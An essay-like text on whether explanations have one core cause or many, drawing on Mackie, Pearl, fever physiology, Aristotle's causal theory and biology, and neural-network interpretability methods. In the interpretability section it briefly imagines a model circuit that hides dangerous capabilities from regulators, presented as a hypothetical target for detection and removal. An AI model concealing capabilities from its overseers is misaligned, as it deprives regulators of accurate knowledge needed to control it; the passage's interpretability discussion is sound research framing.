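# One Core Cause or Many Separate Causes: How Unified Are Explanations of a System's Behaviour?

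## What it means for an explanation to have one core or many causes

An explanation of an event or a thing's characteristics usually includes several factors. These may all derive from one basic cause, or they may have nothing in common beyond the effect they help produce. Aristotle argued that an effect, properly stated, has one cause. Philosophers still dispute whether kinds of things, and good explanations, need a single core. Researchers who look inside neural networks, the computing systems behind today's language models, now test a related question by experiment.

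Three patients on a hospital ward each have a temperature of 40 °C. One has pneumonia, one is reacting badly to a blood transfusion, and one collapsed while working outdoors in a heatwave. *Body temperature abnormalities in non-neurological critically ill patients* sorts the major causes of high temperature into infectious fevers, non-infectious fevers and hyperthermia (overheating), and these patients are an example of each. Someone who asks why they are hot might reasonably expect one, two or three answers.

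In philosophy of science, the explanandum is what needs explaining, here the high temperature, and the explanans is what explains it. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim applied both words to sentences in 1948, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, but the words can equally refer to what the sentences describe. The explanandum can be a single event or a regularity. The explanans can be an event, a property or a mechanism, which is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a behaviour. An explanatory core is one basic feature, or one tightly connected set of features, from which the rest of the explanandum follows. Causes are heterogeneous when several features explain the explanandum and don't derive from one another or from a common source.

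Talk of "many causes" conflates three questions: whether several factors have to act together in a single case, whether different cases of the same effect have different causes, and whether the many traits of one kind of thing come from one source. Evidence on one of these questions may not help answer the other two.

### Factors that act together

Someone strikes a match in a room and a fire breaks out. Without the match there would have been no fire, and without oxygen there would have been none either. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, writes the case as a logical AND: there is a fire only if there is both a match and oxygen. The formula treats the two factors alike, yet most people name the match as the cause. Pearl accounts for the preference with a quantity that he calls the probability of sufficiency. Imagine a situation in which the factor X and the effect Y are both absent, add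 X, and ask how likely Y then becomes:

PS = P[Y(X = 1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0]

Here Y(X = 1) is the value Y would have had if X had been 1. For the match, PS roughly equals the probability that the room contains oxygen, which is close to 1. For oxygen, it roughly equals the probability that someone strikes a match, which is close to 0.

People tend to name the match, rather than oxygen, as the cause of a fire because oxygen is more common. This habit is no evidence that the fire has one core cause. Pearl remarks that a chemist could well treat oxygen as the main cause, since fire is oxidation and the match only raises the temperature at one spot. The need for both factors is also poor evidence that fires differ in their causes. The explanation has two independent parts, since neither oxygen nor the match derives from the other, but every match-lit fire may have the same two.

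### Cases with different causes

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) discusses a house fire that experts trace to an electrical short-circuit. The short-circuit (A) would not have caused the fire without inflammable material nearby (B) and the lack of a well-placed sprinkler (C). An overturned oil stove, with its own accompanying conditions, could also have set the house alight. Mackie therefore writes the complete condition for the fire as "ABC or DEF or GHI", where the factors in each group act together and each group is an alternative way to start the fire. The cause people ordinarily name is often a single factor of the kind Mackie calls an INUS condition. It is not enough by itself, but it is a necessary part of its group, and that group is one of several that could produce the effect.

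John Stuart Mill wrote in *A System of Logic* (1843) that the same effect can come about in more than one way. One of his examples is that "many causes may produce death".

High temperature is an effect of this kind. The hypothalamus, a region of the brain, regulates body heat much as a thermostat regulates a room. *A primary healthcare approach to children with fever* explains that during an infection, immune cells release signalling proteins called cytokines, which travel through the blood to the hypothalamus and trigger the release of prostaglandin E2. It raises the set point, the temperature the body works to maintain, and the body produces extra heat to reach it. In heatstroke, the set point does not change. *Temperature control in sepsis* describes how the body tries to hold its normal temperature, but the heat overwhelms its means of control. The patient with pneumonia and the patient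 from the heatwave have the same temperature for different reasons.

### Traits that go together

An explanation can also address why the signs of a fever occur together. While the temperature is rising, the patient shivers and lies under a blanket. *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, an article on teaching the subject, contrasts this patient with an overheated marathon runner, who sweats profusely. On the classic account, the signs of fever have a single source, a raised set point. The body is now colder than its new target, and the shivering and the blanket both help to close the gap. Such a source is a common cause, which is one factor that produces several effects and so explains why they are correlated.

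Philosophers usually raise this question about kinds, such as chemical elements or animal species, whose members share many traits. Those who believe these traits have a single source often call it the essence, which is what makes a thing the kind of thing it is. For Aristotle, the essence also explains the thing's other characteristic features.

An explanation of fever can have one core or many causes, depending on what it is meant to explain. On the classic account, the signs of fever all have one source. But many different things can trigger a fever, and each needs further conditions, such as a working immune response, before it raises the temperature.

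### How the description changes the answer

Whether the patients on the ward share a cause depends partly on how we state what needs explaining. Medical writers use "fever", "pyrexia" and "hyperthermia" loosely for a range of temperatures above 37 °C. *Potential for Further Mismanagement of Fever During COVID-19 Pandemic* blames this loose usage for confusion about treatment. If we want to explain a temperature of 40 °C, the ward contains at least two different causes. If we want to explain fever in the strict sense, a raised set point, the heatwave patient is excluded and the other two have much in common.

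A defender of single causes can always try to divide an effect until each part has one cause. This is fair when there is a reason for the division other than the wish for a single cause. There is one here, because the set point, the visible signs and the response to drugs all divide the patients into the same groups.

The cause we identify also depends on the contrast the questioner has in mind. Mackie considers the question "What causes influenza?" incomplete until it specifies a population, which he calls the causal field. If the field is human beings in general, the virus is part of the answer because it helps separate those who catch influenza from those who do not. If the field is only people in places where the virus is already present, the virus no longer separates the sick from the healthy, and the answer must be something else, perhaps weak resistance.

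What looks like one core cause can also turn out to be several. *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* hypothesises that the body regulates its temperature through several loops, with no single set point or central controller. Each loop connects the sensing of temperature with a response such as shivering or sweating, and each has its own threshold. On this account, the disease behind a fever shifts the thresholds of these loops. What looks like one change in the whole body is then several changes in the loops, although the disease may still be their common cause.

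Once we have fixed what is being explained, the contrast and the level, whether the cases share a cause is a question of fact rather than taste.

### One core, no core, or a core plus specific causes

The possible answers can be written in Mackie's letters. If there is one core, every group reduces to the same factor A. A and the effect are then coextensive (true of exactly the same things), and A explains whatever else is characteristic of the effect. If there is no core, the formula looks like "AB or CD or EF", and the groups have no letter in common and no common source further back. The intermediate view, a core plus specific causes, has the form "AX or AY or AZ", where A contributes in every case but combines with X, Y or Z to produce the effect. Mackie allows for such a factor, which is necessary for the effect but not sufficient.

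Fever in the strict sense fits the intermediate form fairly well. According to *Antipyretic Use in Noncritically Ill Patients With Fever*, both infectious and non-infectious triggers change the body's temperature set point through prostaglandins. However, *A primary healthcare approach to children with fever* also mentions processes that cause fever without prostaglandin E2.

Factors shared by every group in a formula are easy to find and often explain little. Oxygen appears in every group of the formula for house fires, but it is also present in all the houses that do not burn, so it does not explain why this house burned and the one next door did not. A shared factor counts as a core, or as the core part of a mixed explanation, only if it helps explain the contrast in question.

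Whether an explanation has one core cause or many affects whether it extends from the cases already studied to new ones, and whether a single intervention changes them all. Paracetamol and ibuprofen lower a fever by acting against prostaglandin E2, so a doctor can expect them to work even before identifying the trigger. *Fever and Antipyretic Supported by Traditional Chinese Medicine* explains that they fail in heatstroke because hyperthermia involves no pyrogens (fever-producing substances) for them to counter. *Pyrexia*, a review of high temperature in intensive care, recommends using the response to these drugs as one way to tell fever from hyperthermia.

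Each specific cause needs its own treatment. Paracetamol lowers a fever but does not treat the pneumonia causing it, and an antibiotic that cures pneumonia does nothing for a transfusion reaction. Measuring the part that these fevers share may not reveal which specific cause is at work. According to *Pyrexia*, the height of the temperature gives little help in distinguishing infectious from non-infectious fevers, so the doctor has to investigate further.

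An intervention that works in every case can be weak evidence for a core cause, because it may act on the effect rather than on anything that produced it. Immersion in cold water cools patients with pneumonia and patients with heatstroke because it removes heat from the body, whatever the source. It would work just as well if the earlier causes had nothing in common. Success in every case is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where in the causal chain the intervention acts. Failure in some cases is more informative, provided the intervention reached its target.

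### What a reader needs to know about neural networks

Researchers can intervene much more finely on neural networks than on patients, because they can switch off one part of a network and run exactly the same input again. A network consists of simple numerical operations with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which an automatic training procedure sets. The designers choose how the network learns but not what it learns, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for looking inside.

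The operations come in layers, each working on the output of the layers before it. A neuron is a single unit within a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. The activations at one place in the network form a list of numbers, which researchers can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of words or parts of words. A transformer's attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and its MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, blocks of neurons) transform the information at each position. Heads and MLPs add their results to a running total called the residual stream, so a researcher can treat the activity at any layer as a sum and ask what each component contributed.

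Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them awkward units of explanation. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties that a network represents in its internal activity, often as directions in the space of activations. If h is the list of activations and φ is the direction, the projection φᵀh measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding φ to h or subtracting it should change the behaviour associated with the feature. Barez and colleagues regard such directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings but not others.

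A sparse autoencoder is a separate network used to find candidate features in the original network. It learns to reconstruct the original network's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few of them for any one input. Some of these directions may play no causal role in the original network. Their number also depends on the experimenter's settings, so one broad feature may split into several narrower ones, and the original network does not determine how far to split it.

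A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite a circuit in which two attention heads together let a model learn from the text in its prompt. The behaviour needs both heads, much as a fire needs both a match and oxygen. Researchers find out what depends on a component by ablating it, which means switching its activity off or replacing it with something uninformative, such as its average over many inputs. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes accordingly. They also use ablation to measure a circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the full network's behaviour the circuit reproduces when the rest of the network is ablated.

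A transfer test checks whether a circuit found on one set of inputs also explains the network's behaviour on another set. This is the same question as in the ward example of pneumonia and heatstroke. The test may show that one mechanism covers both sets, or that the network relies on a collection of heuristics, simple rules that each give a right or nearly right answer on a limited range of inputs.

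Barez and colleagues warn that even when an intervention shows that a direction controls a behaviour, that direction may be only one of several structures that represent the same concept. They also warn that an analysis can find a real causal path and miss others.

The level of description matters here, as it did with fever. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. As in biology, mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and the most useful level depends on what the researcher wants to predict or control. They imagine three circuits that a search for deception might find. One hides dangerous capabilities from regulators, one withholds the home addresses of public figures, and one declines to diagnose chest pain and sends the user to emergency care. A developer would want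 to remove the first and keep the others. The differences between the circuits are ethical, and all three could still share a component that suppresses information. If they did, a developer who ablated that component to stop the concealment from regulators would expose the home addresses too.

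## Aristotle's argument that one effect has one cause

A vine and a fig tree both drop their leaves in autumn. In *Posterior Analytics*, a fourth-century BC treatise on scientific knowledge, Aristotle asks whether they must do so for the same reason. The hospital ward example raised the same question about patients. Aristotle thinks the reason must be the same, provided that leaf-shedding is a single effect and that we have found the kind of thing it properly belongs to. Nearly all the difficulty of the argument comes from these two conditions. The main discussion is in chapters 16 and 17 of the second book, and it relies on an earlier one, in chapters 4 and 5 of the first book, about how to find the proper subject of an attribute.

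### What a demonstration has to do

At the start of the second book, Aristotle lists "is it so?" and "why is it so?" as separate questions, and an argument can answer one without answering the other. His example in I.13 is the planets, which do not twinkle as stars do. One argument is that whatever does not twinkle is near, the planets do not twinkle, and so the planets are near. This establishes that they are near but does not explain why, because their steady light does not make them near. The argument that gives a reason starts from their nearness instead. Whatever is near does not twinkle, the planets are near, and so they do not twinkle.

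Both arguments are syllogisms. Two premises share a term, the middle term, which drops out of the conclusion. The pattern that matters here is:

A belongs to every B; B belongs to every C; therefore A belongs to every C.

A demonstration in the strict sense is a syllogism whose middle term, B, is the reason why a subject, C, has an attribute, A. The fact that C is A is the explanandum, and B supplies the explanans. "Cause" is the usual but imprecise translation of Aristotle's word *aition*. Angioni, in *Causality and Coextensiveness in Aristotle's Posterior Analytics 1. 13*, takes an *aition* to be anything in the world that makes something else what it is, including an attribute, an event or an essence, and suggests that "ground" might be a better word.

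A premise can be true of a subject without giving the cause of the effect. Aristotle rejects the explanation that walls do not breathe because they are not animals. If that were the cause, being an animal should cause breathing, but some animals do not breathe. Angioni reads this as a general requirement that the primary cause of an effect be coextensive with it, meaning that the cause is present in exactly the cases where the effect is. A factor that fails this requirement is not the primary cause, though meeting it does not prove that a factor is the cause.

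### The question and the uniqueness requirement

II.16 begins with a puzzle about coextension. Suppose that all broad-leaved plants, and only they, shed their leaves. We can then prove that vines shed their leaves from the fact that their leaves are broad, and equally well prove that their leaves are broad from the fact that they shed them. Aristotle replies that a cause is prior to its effect, so the two cannot cause each other. He uses definitions to decide which is the cause. The definition of a lunar eclipse includes the earth's coming between the sun and the moon, but we can describe the earth's position without mentioning eclipses, so the earth's position explains the eclipse.

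He then asks whether a single effect can have more than one cause. Suppose A belongs to D because of B, and to E because of C. The presence of either cause guarantees the effect, but the presence of the effect guarantees only that one cause or another is at work. Mackie's house fire, with its short-circuit and its oil stove, has this structure. Zuppolini (2018), in *Explanation and Essence in Posterior Analytics II 16-17*, calls the principle that would exclude it the uniqueness requirement:

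∀x∀y((x is explanatory of y) → ∀z(z is explanatory of y → z = x))

Aristotle argues that if something explains an effect, nothing else explains that effect. "Explains" has a strong sense here. A demonstration may have several steps, each with its own middle term, but the requirement applies only to the determining factor, which Aristotle calls the primary middle term.

The formula also leaves something out. As Zuppolini points out, explanation in these chapters always has three places: x explains y *for* some subject. If we write E(x, y, s) for "x explains why s has y", there are two requirements that are easy to confuse:

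One cause for each kind of subject: if E(x, y, s) and E(z, y, s), then x = z.

One cause for all subjects: if E(x, y, s) and E(z, y, t), then x = z.

Someone could accept that vines shed their leaves for one reason (the weaker requirement) but deny that figs shed theirs for the same reason (the stronger one). The question in II.16 is about the stronger requirement.

Aristotle argues that an effect has the same cause in every case when the connection is "universal and commensurate", which means that the attribute belongs to the whole of the subject and to nothing else. Suppose that every C (the subject) is B (the cause), and every B is A (the effect). If every A is also C, then every B is C, and the three terms cover exactly the same things. The cause is then present in every case of the effect, so no case needs a different cause. But coextension alone doesn't identify a single cause, since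 two different features might both be coextensive with the same effect, as broad leaves and thickened sap are in Aristotle's example. He also needs a reason to count one of them as the primary cause, and he takes it from the definition of the effect.

### Why vines and figs shed their leaves

Figs shed their leaves too, so leaf-shedding extends beyond vines and beyond figs, but not beyond all the leaf-shedding species taken together. In II.17 Aristotle therefore explains why vines shed their leaves in two stages. First, vines belong to a wider kind, broad-leaved plants, which shed their leaves. Second, broad-leaved plants shed their leaves because sap coagulates where the leaf-stalk joins the stem, and a plant sheds its leaves when this happens.

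The explanation for the fig has the same two stages, with only "vine" replaced by "fig". An explanation that appealed to some peculiarity of vines would not have covered the fig, even if every vine had the peculiarity. Aristotle adds that leaf-shedding is the coagulation of sap, so the middle term in the second stage also defines the effect.

The botany is wrong, because larches shed their needles and hollies keep their broad leaves. Aristotle hedges with "or something of the sort", and Zuppolini warns against treating such examples as Aristotle's considered scientific views. But the failure shows how the method is supposed to work. An Aristotelian has to either find a kind that includes larches and vines but excludes hollies, or argue that what larches do is a different effect. Aristotle makes one of these two moves whenever an effect seems to have several causes.

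### Widening the subject

Greek mathematicians knew that proportions alternate, meaning that the second and third terms can change places. Since 2 is to 4 as 3 is to 6, 2 is to 3 as 4 is to 6. The same is true of lines with those lengths. In I.5 Aristotle recalls that people once proved this separately for numbers, lines, solids and times. They differ in kind and had no common name, so nobody treated them as one subject. By his own day a single proof covered them all. In II.17 Aristotle says that the cause for lines and the cause for numbers are different in one way and the same in another. They are different if we think of lines as lines, which divides the subject too finely, and the same if we think of both lines and numbers as things that stand in a certain ratio.

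His other example is the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. An isosceles triangle, which has two equal sides, has this property, but in I.4 Aristotle denies that it belongs to the isosceles "universally", because other triangles have it too. The proof uses a line through the top corner parallel to the base. The angles between this line and the two sides equal the base angles, and together with the top angle they form a straight line, which is two right angles. The proof doesn't depend on any sides being equal, so an explanation that mentioned the equal sides would include an unnecessary detail.

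A cause can be too narrow in the same way. Two lines that cross a third at equal angles never meet, whether the angles are 90 degrees or 70. Saying that they never meet because the angles are right angles is therefore too narrow, though the conclusion does follow. Angioni (2014), in *Aristotle on Necessary Principles and on Explaining Through the Essence of X*, uses this case from I.5 to distinguish a premise from which the conclusion follows from one that properly explains it.

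Suppose a geometer proves the angle theorem separately for equilateral, isosceles and scalene triangles, which together include every triangle. She can now truly assert it of everything that is "equilateral or isosceles or scalene", and among triangles the attribute is coextensive with that subject. Aristotle says that she still does not know it of the triangle. According to Zuppolini, she has covered the cases in number without grasping the kind to which they belong. Her list also does not show why the theorem holds. Each entry is defined by how the sides compare in length, and a figure can lose that relation and keep the angle sum. She needs the feature that every figure on the list has and that the proof uses, which is having three straight sides.

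This argument against lists depends on the listed items sharing a common reason that the list leaves out. It has much less force against "quadruped or bird" as the subject of long life if the two groups live long for different reasons. A modern critic of disjunctive explanations would need a further argument for that case.

Widening may also fail. In I.23 Aristotle says that two subjects that share an attribute do not always have it through a common middle term. Finding one for the proportionals was a mathematical achievement, and a similar search might have failed.

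### Splitting the effect

In II.17 Aristotle says that similarity has different causes in figures and in colours, because the similarity itself differs. Figures are similar when their sides are proportional and their angles equal. Colours are similar because we perceive them as the same, "or something else of the sort". Since one word covers two attributes, each with its own cause, there is no wider kind to look for.

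Aristotle calls things homonymous when they share a name but the name is defined differently for each. A riverbank and a savings bank are an extreme case, because they share only the word. Zuppolini classes similarity as a weaker case, because similar figures and similar colours both have some kind of likeness, and "similar" is not ambiguous in ordinary speech. The difference in definition appears only when we try to say what that likeness is.

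Aristotle briefly mentions a third case, in which connections are the same by analogy and their middle terms are analogous too. Zuppolini illustrates this with bone and fish-spine, which do corresponding jobs in different animals. Analogy is consistent with each effect having one cause, because there were two effects with two names from the start.

Long life is the hard case. Aristotle closes II.17 by suggesting that quadrupeds live long because they lack bile, and birds because they have a dry constitution, "or certainly something different". Laid out as demonstrations, the two run in parallel. Animals without bile live long, and quadrupeds have no bile, so quadrupeds live long. Animals with dry bodies live long, and birds have dry bodies, so birds live long. The conclusions share an attribute, and the middle terms have nothing in common. (The example is rough even by Aristotle's lights.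 Zuppolini notes that the claim about bile can fit only some quadrupeds, and that Aristotle elsewhere extends it to dolphins.)

Zuppolini treats this as another case of splitting. On his reading, a science can define quadruped-longevity, which is quadrupeds living long because they lack bile, and bird-longevity, which is birds living long because their bodies are dry, but there is no long life in general for it to define. He argues from the opening of II.17, where Aristotle makes the middle term an account of the attribute. One attribute cannot have two incompatible definitions, so two middle terms require two attributes, each of which satisfies the uniqueness requirement. He adds that Aristotle, who wrote a treatise on length of life, would hardly have excluded the subject from science.

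The wording at the end of the chapter favours a simpler reading. Aristotle imagines an attribute A that belongs to one group of species because of B and also belongs to a second group, which must have its own common cause, C. He concludes that different causes can produce "the same effect", but only in subjects that differ in species. Jonathan Barnes, whose commentary is the standard one in English, takes this literally. *Aristotle on multiple demonstration* (Comay del Junco, 2019) reports his view that one attribute can have different explanations in different types of thing, but not in different individuals of the same species. Another remark in the passage supports Barnes. Aristotle says that A must extend further than B, since otherwise nothing would make B the cause of A rather than the reverse. If A were already bird-longevity, it would extend no further than its cause.

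So the text contains the stronger requirement for some effects but, on its most natural reading, only the weaker one for long life. Zuppolini's version makes the doctrine tidier, but only by taking "the same effect" loosely in Aristotle's conclusion.

### Whose essence does the explaining?

In the explanation of leaf-shedding, "broad-leaved" describes the plants and "coagulation of sap" describes the shedding. Scholars disagree about which of them is the cause Aristotle is looking for. The answer affects the scope of his thesis. If the cause is the essence of the subject, one essence could explain a great many attributes, but if it is the essence of the attribute, each attribute has its own cause.

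Michael Ferejohn, in *Formal Causes* (2013), finds both models in II.16-17 and regards the appeal to the subject's essence as Aristotle's official one. Angioni argues instead for the attribute, or more exactly for the whole fact that the subject has it. Human beings can learn to read because they are rational animals, so here the subject's essence is the right explanation. But rationality is not the right explanation of their mortality. For Aristotle, living things are mortal because their vital functions depend on an unstable mixture of the four elements, and humans would die even if they were not rational. In Angioni's analysis, the proper cause must guarantee the effect, be necessary for it, and make it what it is. As a cause of mortality, rationality meets only the first condition.

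David Bronstein, in *Aristotle on Knowledge and Learning* (2016), and Zuppolini hold that a complete demonstration uses both essences. On their reading, the link between coagulating sap and shedding leaves needs no further explanation, because shedding leaves is defined by the coagulation of sap. But the demonstration must also explain why sap coagulates in broad-leaved plants, and that chain of reasons has to continue until it reaches what it is to be a broad-leaved plant. Ferejohn objects that Aristotle never joins the two halves. Zuppolini replies that II.16-17 deals with a different problem, so Aristotle's silence there is weak evidence against the reading.

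The combined view seems right about the structure of a full explanation, and Angioni accepts that the two essences are connected, since being a rational animal entails having a body made from the unstable mixture. But he denies that proper causation is transitive. On his view, rationality entails the mixture and the mixture explains mortality, but rationality is not the proper explanation of mortality. If he is right, a kind with ten characteristic attributes may have ten proper causes, one for each. Every effect could then have one cause without there being an explanatory core behind the kind as a whole. Someone who argues for a core must also show that all ten causes derive from the essence and that this derivation explains them.

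### Is the thesis true by definition?

An opponent can object that Aristotle's claim is impossible to refute, because he can answer any example of one effect with two causes by saying that there were two effects. His definitions add to the problem. He defines thunder as the noise of fire being extinguished in the clouds. If that is what thunder is, the statement that thunder comes from the extinction of fire could not have turned out false, and it is hard to see what it explains. *Essence and Cause* (Sirkel, 2018) raises a related difficulty for scholars who say that an essence "makes a thing what it is". Nothing explains itself, so the explanans must be distinct from the explanandum, but in that formula the two seem to be the same thing.

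The best reply begins with a description of the effect that leaves out the cause. Aristotle sometimes phrases the question about thunder as why a certain noise occurs in the clouds. Zuppolini notes that "noise" can then replace "thunder" in the syllogism, and that the full definition, which includes the cause, comes at the end of the inquiry. Someone who starts with a noise in the clouds does not know whether it always has the same cause. It might have had two, so having a single cause is not part of what the words mean. It is a standard for deciding, after the investigation, whether the noise is one effect or several that share a name.

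Such a standard has content only if an effect can fail to meet it, and some can. Widening fails when nobody can find a reason common to all the cases, and splitting fails when the parts have no regular cause either. Zuppolini accepts that the effect then has no scientific explanation. A defender could easily invent a subject coextensive with the effect, but that would not save the thesis. In Aristotle's own example in II.17, having external angles equal to four right angles is coextensive with the class of all figures that have this property, but naming that class explains nothing. The subject has to be a kind that we can identify without mentioning the effect.

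The reply is convincing for similarity. We can tell the two sorts of similarity apart before we know their causes, one by comparing angles and sides and the other by looking at colours. The reply is much weaker for long life, because we count the years of a horse and of a raven in the same way. If our only reason to distinguish two kinds of longevity is that they have different causes, the opponent is right, and the split protects the thesis from evidence. The split between fever and heatstroke had other support, such as the response to drugs. Aristotle would do better to keep to his closing sentence and allow that long life is one effect with a different cause in each kind of animal.

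The weaker requirement is still a claim that could be false. It says that members of one species never owe a characteristic attribute to different causes, so it would fail if half of all ravens lived long because they were dry and the rest for some unrelated reason. At the beginning of II.17, Aristotle limits the claim to effects that belong to their subjects essentially, and says that the causes may differ where the connection is accidental. The patients on the ward therefore don't refute it, although they are all human and their temperatures have different causes, because nobody has a temperature of 40 °C simply by being human. Nor does a house burn down simply by being a house. This limit protects the thesis from most everyday counterexamples, but it also means that we can learn little from it about particular fires and fevers.

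### Several demonstrations of one thing

Chapter I.29 appears to contradict even the weaker requirement. Aristotle says there that the same connection between a subject and an attribute can have several demonstrations, and that their middle terms can come from different series. His example is that whoever feels pleasure undergoes change. We can prove this with alteration as the middle term, since to feel pleasure is to alter and to alter is to change, or with relaxation as the middle term.

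Barnes thinks Aristotle has shown only that several valid arguments can support the same conclusion, which nobody would deny, and Zuppolini agrees that "demonstration" has a weaker sense in this chapter. Angioni's view, which leads to much the same result, is that many causes may somehow explain a fact, but only one explains it in the most appropriate way.

Comay del Junco defends a stronger reading, on which both arguments are explanatory. She distinguishes the case in II.16-17, where A belongs to D because of B and not C, and to E because of C and not B, from the case in I.29, where both middle terms apply to the same subject and neither excludes the other. Aristotle can therefore reject the first arrangement in subjects of the same species while accepting the second. She argues that there is reason to want several demonstrations because Aristotle recognises four kinds of cause, including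 what a thing is made of and what it is for, and argues in II.11 that each can serve as a middle term. On this account, human beings have hair on their heads both because of the moisture and heat there and because the brain needs protection.

The example in I.29 is too obscure to decide between these readings. Comay del Junco observes that it rests on a view of pleasure that Aristotle rejects elsewhere, and that coming to rest looks like another kind of change, which would put both middle terms in the same series. Her stronger evidence is that in his biology, Aristotle regularly gives two explanations of one animal part. If those count as demonstrations, the uniqueness requirement must be further qualified to say that an effect has one cause of each type, so someone who asks what a part is made of and then what it is for should expect two answers.

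## Aristotle on animals: general causes and specific ones

Studies of animals make up about 60 per cent of Aristotle's surviving works on nature, by Falcon's count in *Pre-explanatory and Explanatory Strategies in Aristotle's Study of Animals*. In many of them he explains why animals have the parts they do, so they are a good test of his thesis that one effect has one cause. They also bear on whether the causes of different parts are related, which the thesis leaves open. Even if an ox's horns, teeth and stomachs each have a single cause, those causes may be unrelated.

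### What defines an animal

In *Metaphysics* VII.12, Aristotle asks why a human being, if it is a two-footed animal, is one thing rather than two, an animal and something two-footed. His general answer, as Gill explains in *Unity of definition in Metaphysics*, is that a definition has several parts but is one if the thing it defines is one. The *Iliad*, by contrast, is one only because its twenty-four books are tied together. Aristotle's answer leaves open what makes the defined thing one.

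In VII.12 Aristotle answers for definitions that come from division, a method Plato and his students used, which starts with a broad class and splits it repeatedly. The broad class, or genus, causes no trouble, because nothing is an animal without being some particular kind of animal. Carr, in *Aristotle's Use of "Genus" in Logic, Philosophy and Science*, describes the genus as a sort of matter underlying the differentiae, which are the features that mark off one kind from another. The unity of the definition therefore depends on the differentiae, and Aristotle requires each one to divide the one before it:

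footed → two-footed → cleft-footed

Having cleft feet is a way of having feet, so the last term in the definition includes the earlier ones, and we could leave those out. Aristotle concludes that the final differentia, or distinguishing feature, is the thing's form and substance.

The last term includes the earlier ones but doesn't explain them. An animal with cleft feet must have feet, but it doesn't have feet because they are cleft. Even a perfect definition of this sort would not be an explanatory core until someone showed that the animal's other features follow from it.

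In *On the Parts of Animals* I.2-3, Aristotle argues that a single line of division cannot define an animal. The line above would be enough for human beings if they were only cleft-footed animals, but they are more than that, so their definition also needs differentiae from other lines. We also cannot fit all the differentiae into one line by switching to an unrelated feature partway, as when we divide feathered animals into wild and tame. Tameness is not a way of being feathered, and Aristotle compares the result to a string of sentences joined by conjunctions.

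Aristotle has other objections to splitting classes in two. One branch is often defined by a lack, such as "featherless", and a lack has no varieties to divide further. Some ants fly and others do not, so a division into flying and walking animals puts ants in both classes. If every split produced two branches, the number of animal species would have to be a power of two.

Aristotle's remedy is to begin with groups that people already recognise, such as birds and fish, and to use many differentiae from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Biology* (2006), the zoologist divides wings into forms of wing, beaks into forms of beak, and so on for all the features that go together in the group. A kind of bird then has a set of final differentiae, one from each line of division.

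The two works need not contradict each other. *Metaphysics* VII.12 can be read as explaining what unifies a single line of division, and Aristotle presents it as only a first statement about division. But if being winged, beaked and two-footed are on separate lines, something must make them more than a list, and we can't learn what it is from division. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, division does not distinguish an animal's causally basic features from those that depend on them, so we need Aristotle's explanations to do that.

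### Horns, teeth and stomachs

Oxen, sheep, goats and deer have horns, no front teeth in the upper jaw, and several stomachs. In III.2 and III.14 of *On the Parts of Animals*, Aristotle connects these traits in a chain:

surplus earthy matter → horns → no upper front teeth → several stomachs

According to Aristotle, bone is made of earthy matter, and large animals have more of this matter than they need. The surplus flows to the upper part of the body, where in some animals it forms horns. Earth that goes into horns is not available for teeth, so these animals lack upper front teeth and chew badly. Their four stomachs make up for this by gradually breaking down the food, which enters the first almost whole and reaches the last as a smooth pulp.

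In *Posterior Analytics* II.14, Aristotle explains both the extra stomach and the missing teeth of horned animals by a single cause, their horns. The causal chain is less straightforward in his zoological works.

In the passage that Connell (2025) quotes in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the treatise, the same surplus goes to teeth and tusks in some animals and to horns in others, so the surplus does not by itself lead to horns. Horns are for defence, and Aristotle says that many-toed animals lack them because they have other defences, such as claws or fighting teeth. The explanation therefore has two starting points, the material and the need for a weapon, and neither derives from the other. This fits his view in I.1 that a student of nature should give both the purpose of a part and whatever is necessary for it. An axe has to be hard to split wood, so it has to be made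 of bronze or iron. The purpose determines the material of an axe, whereas the material for horns is present anyway and the animal's nature puts it to use.

Female deer are a difficulty for the next link, because they have no horns but lack the same teeth as the males. Aristotle replies that the females are horn-bearing animals by nature, and have no horns because horns would be useless and even harmful to them. This keeps them in the right group but weakens the explanation, because a female that uses no earthy material for horns should have some left for teeth.

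Camels have no horns, but like oxen they lack upper front teeth and have several stomachs. Aristotle uses the missing teeth to explain the stomachs in oxen, whereas in camels the stomachs help explain the missing teeth. A camel eats thorny food, so it needs the stomachs more than the teeth, and the earthy material that would have formed the teeth hardens its palate instead. Having horns fails Aristotle's own test for the primary cause of having several stomachs, because camels have the stomachs without the horns.

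The ox and the camel both have a limited supply of earthy matter, so more in one part of the body means less in another. This explains why some parts are missing when others are large. The ox's need for a weapon and the camel's need to digest thorns explain where the matter goes. In the notation used earlier for Mackie's fires, the formula is AX or AY, where A is the shared limit and X and Y are the different needs of each animal.

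### The elephant's trunk

Elephants use their long noses to feed themselves and to tear up trees. In II.16 Aristotle explains the nose's length by combining general facts with much more specific ones. Like many other animals, elephants have lungs and blood and must breathe air. They also get food from swamps and are too heavy to get back to dry land quickly. They therefore need to breathe while in the water, and a long nostril lets them do it, as a breathing tube does for a diver.

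Aristotle argues that an elephant's nose has to be soft enough to bend, because a long, stiff one would get in the way of feeding. He compares it to the horns of certain oxen that reportedly have to walk backwards as they graze. Other many-toed quadrupeds use their forefeet partly as hands, but an elephant's forefeet can do little except hold up its weight, so it uses its flexible nose as a hand.

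| What needs explaining | General facts | Facts about elephants |
|---|---|---|
| The nose is a nostril | Animals with lungs breathe air | |
| It is long | Animals with lungs breathe air | They feed in swamps and are too heavy to leave the water quickly |
| It bends | Animals have to reach their food | The nose is already very long |
| It serves as a hand | Many-toed quadrupeds use their forefeet as hands | Their weight makes the forefeet mere supports |

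Weight appears twice in the table, so the explanation has some unity. But living in swamps does not follow from being heavy, and neither follows from having lungs. These are different kinds of causes that act together, like the match and the oxygen.

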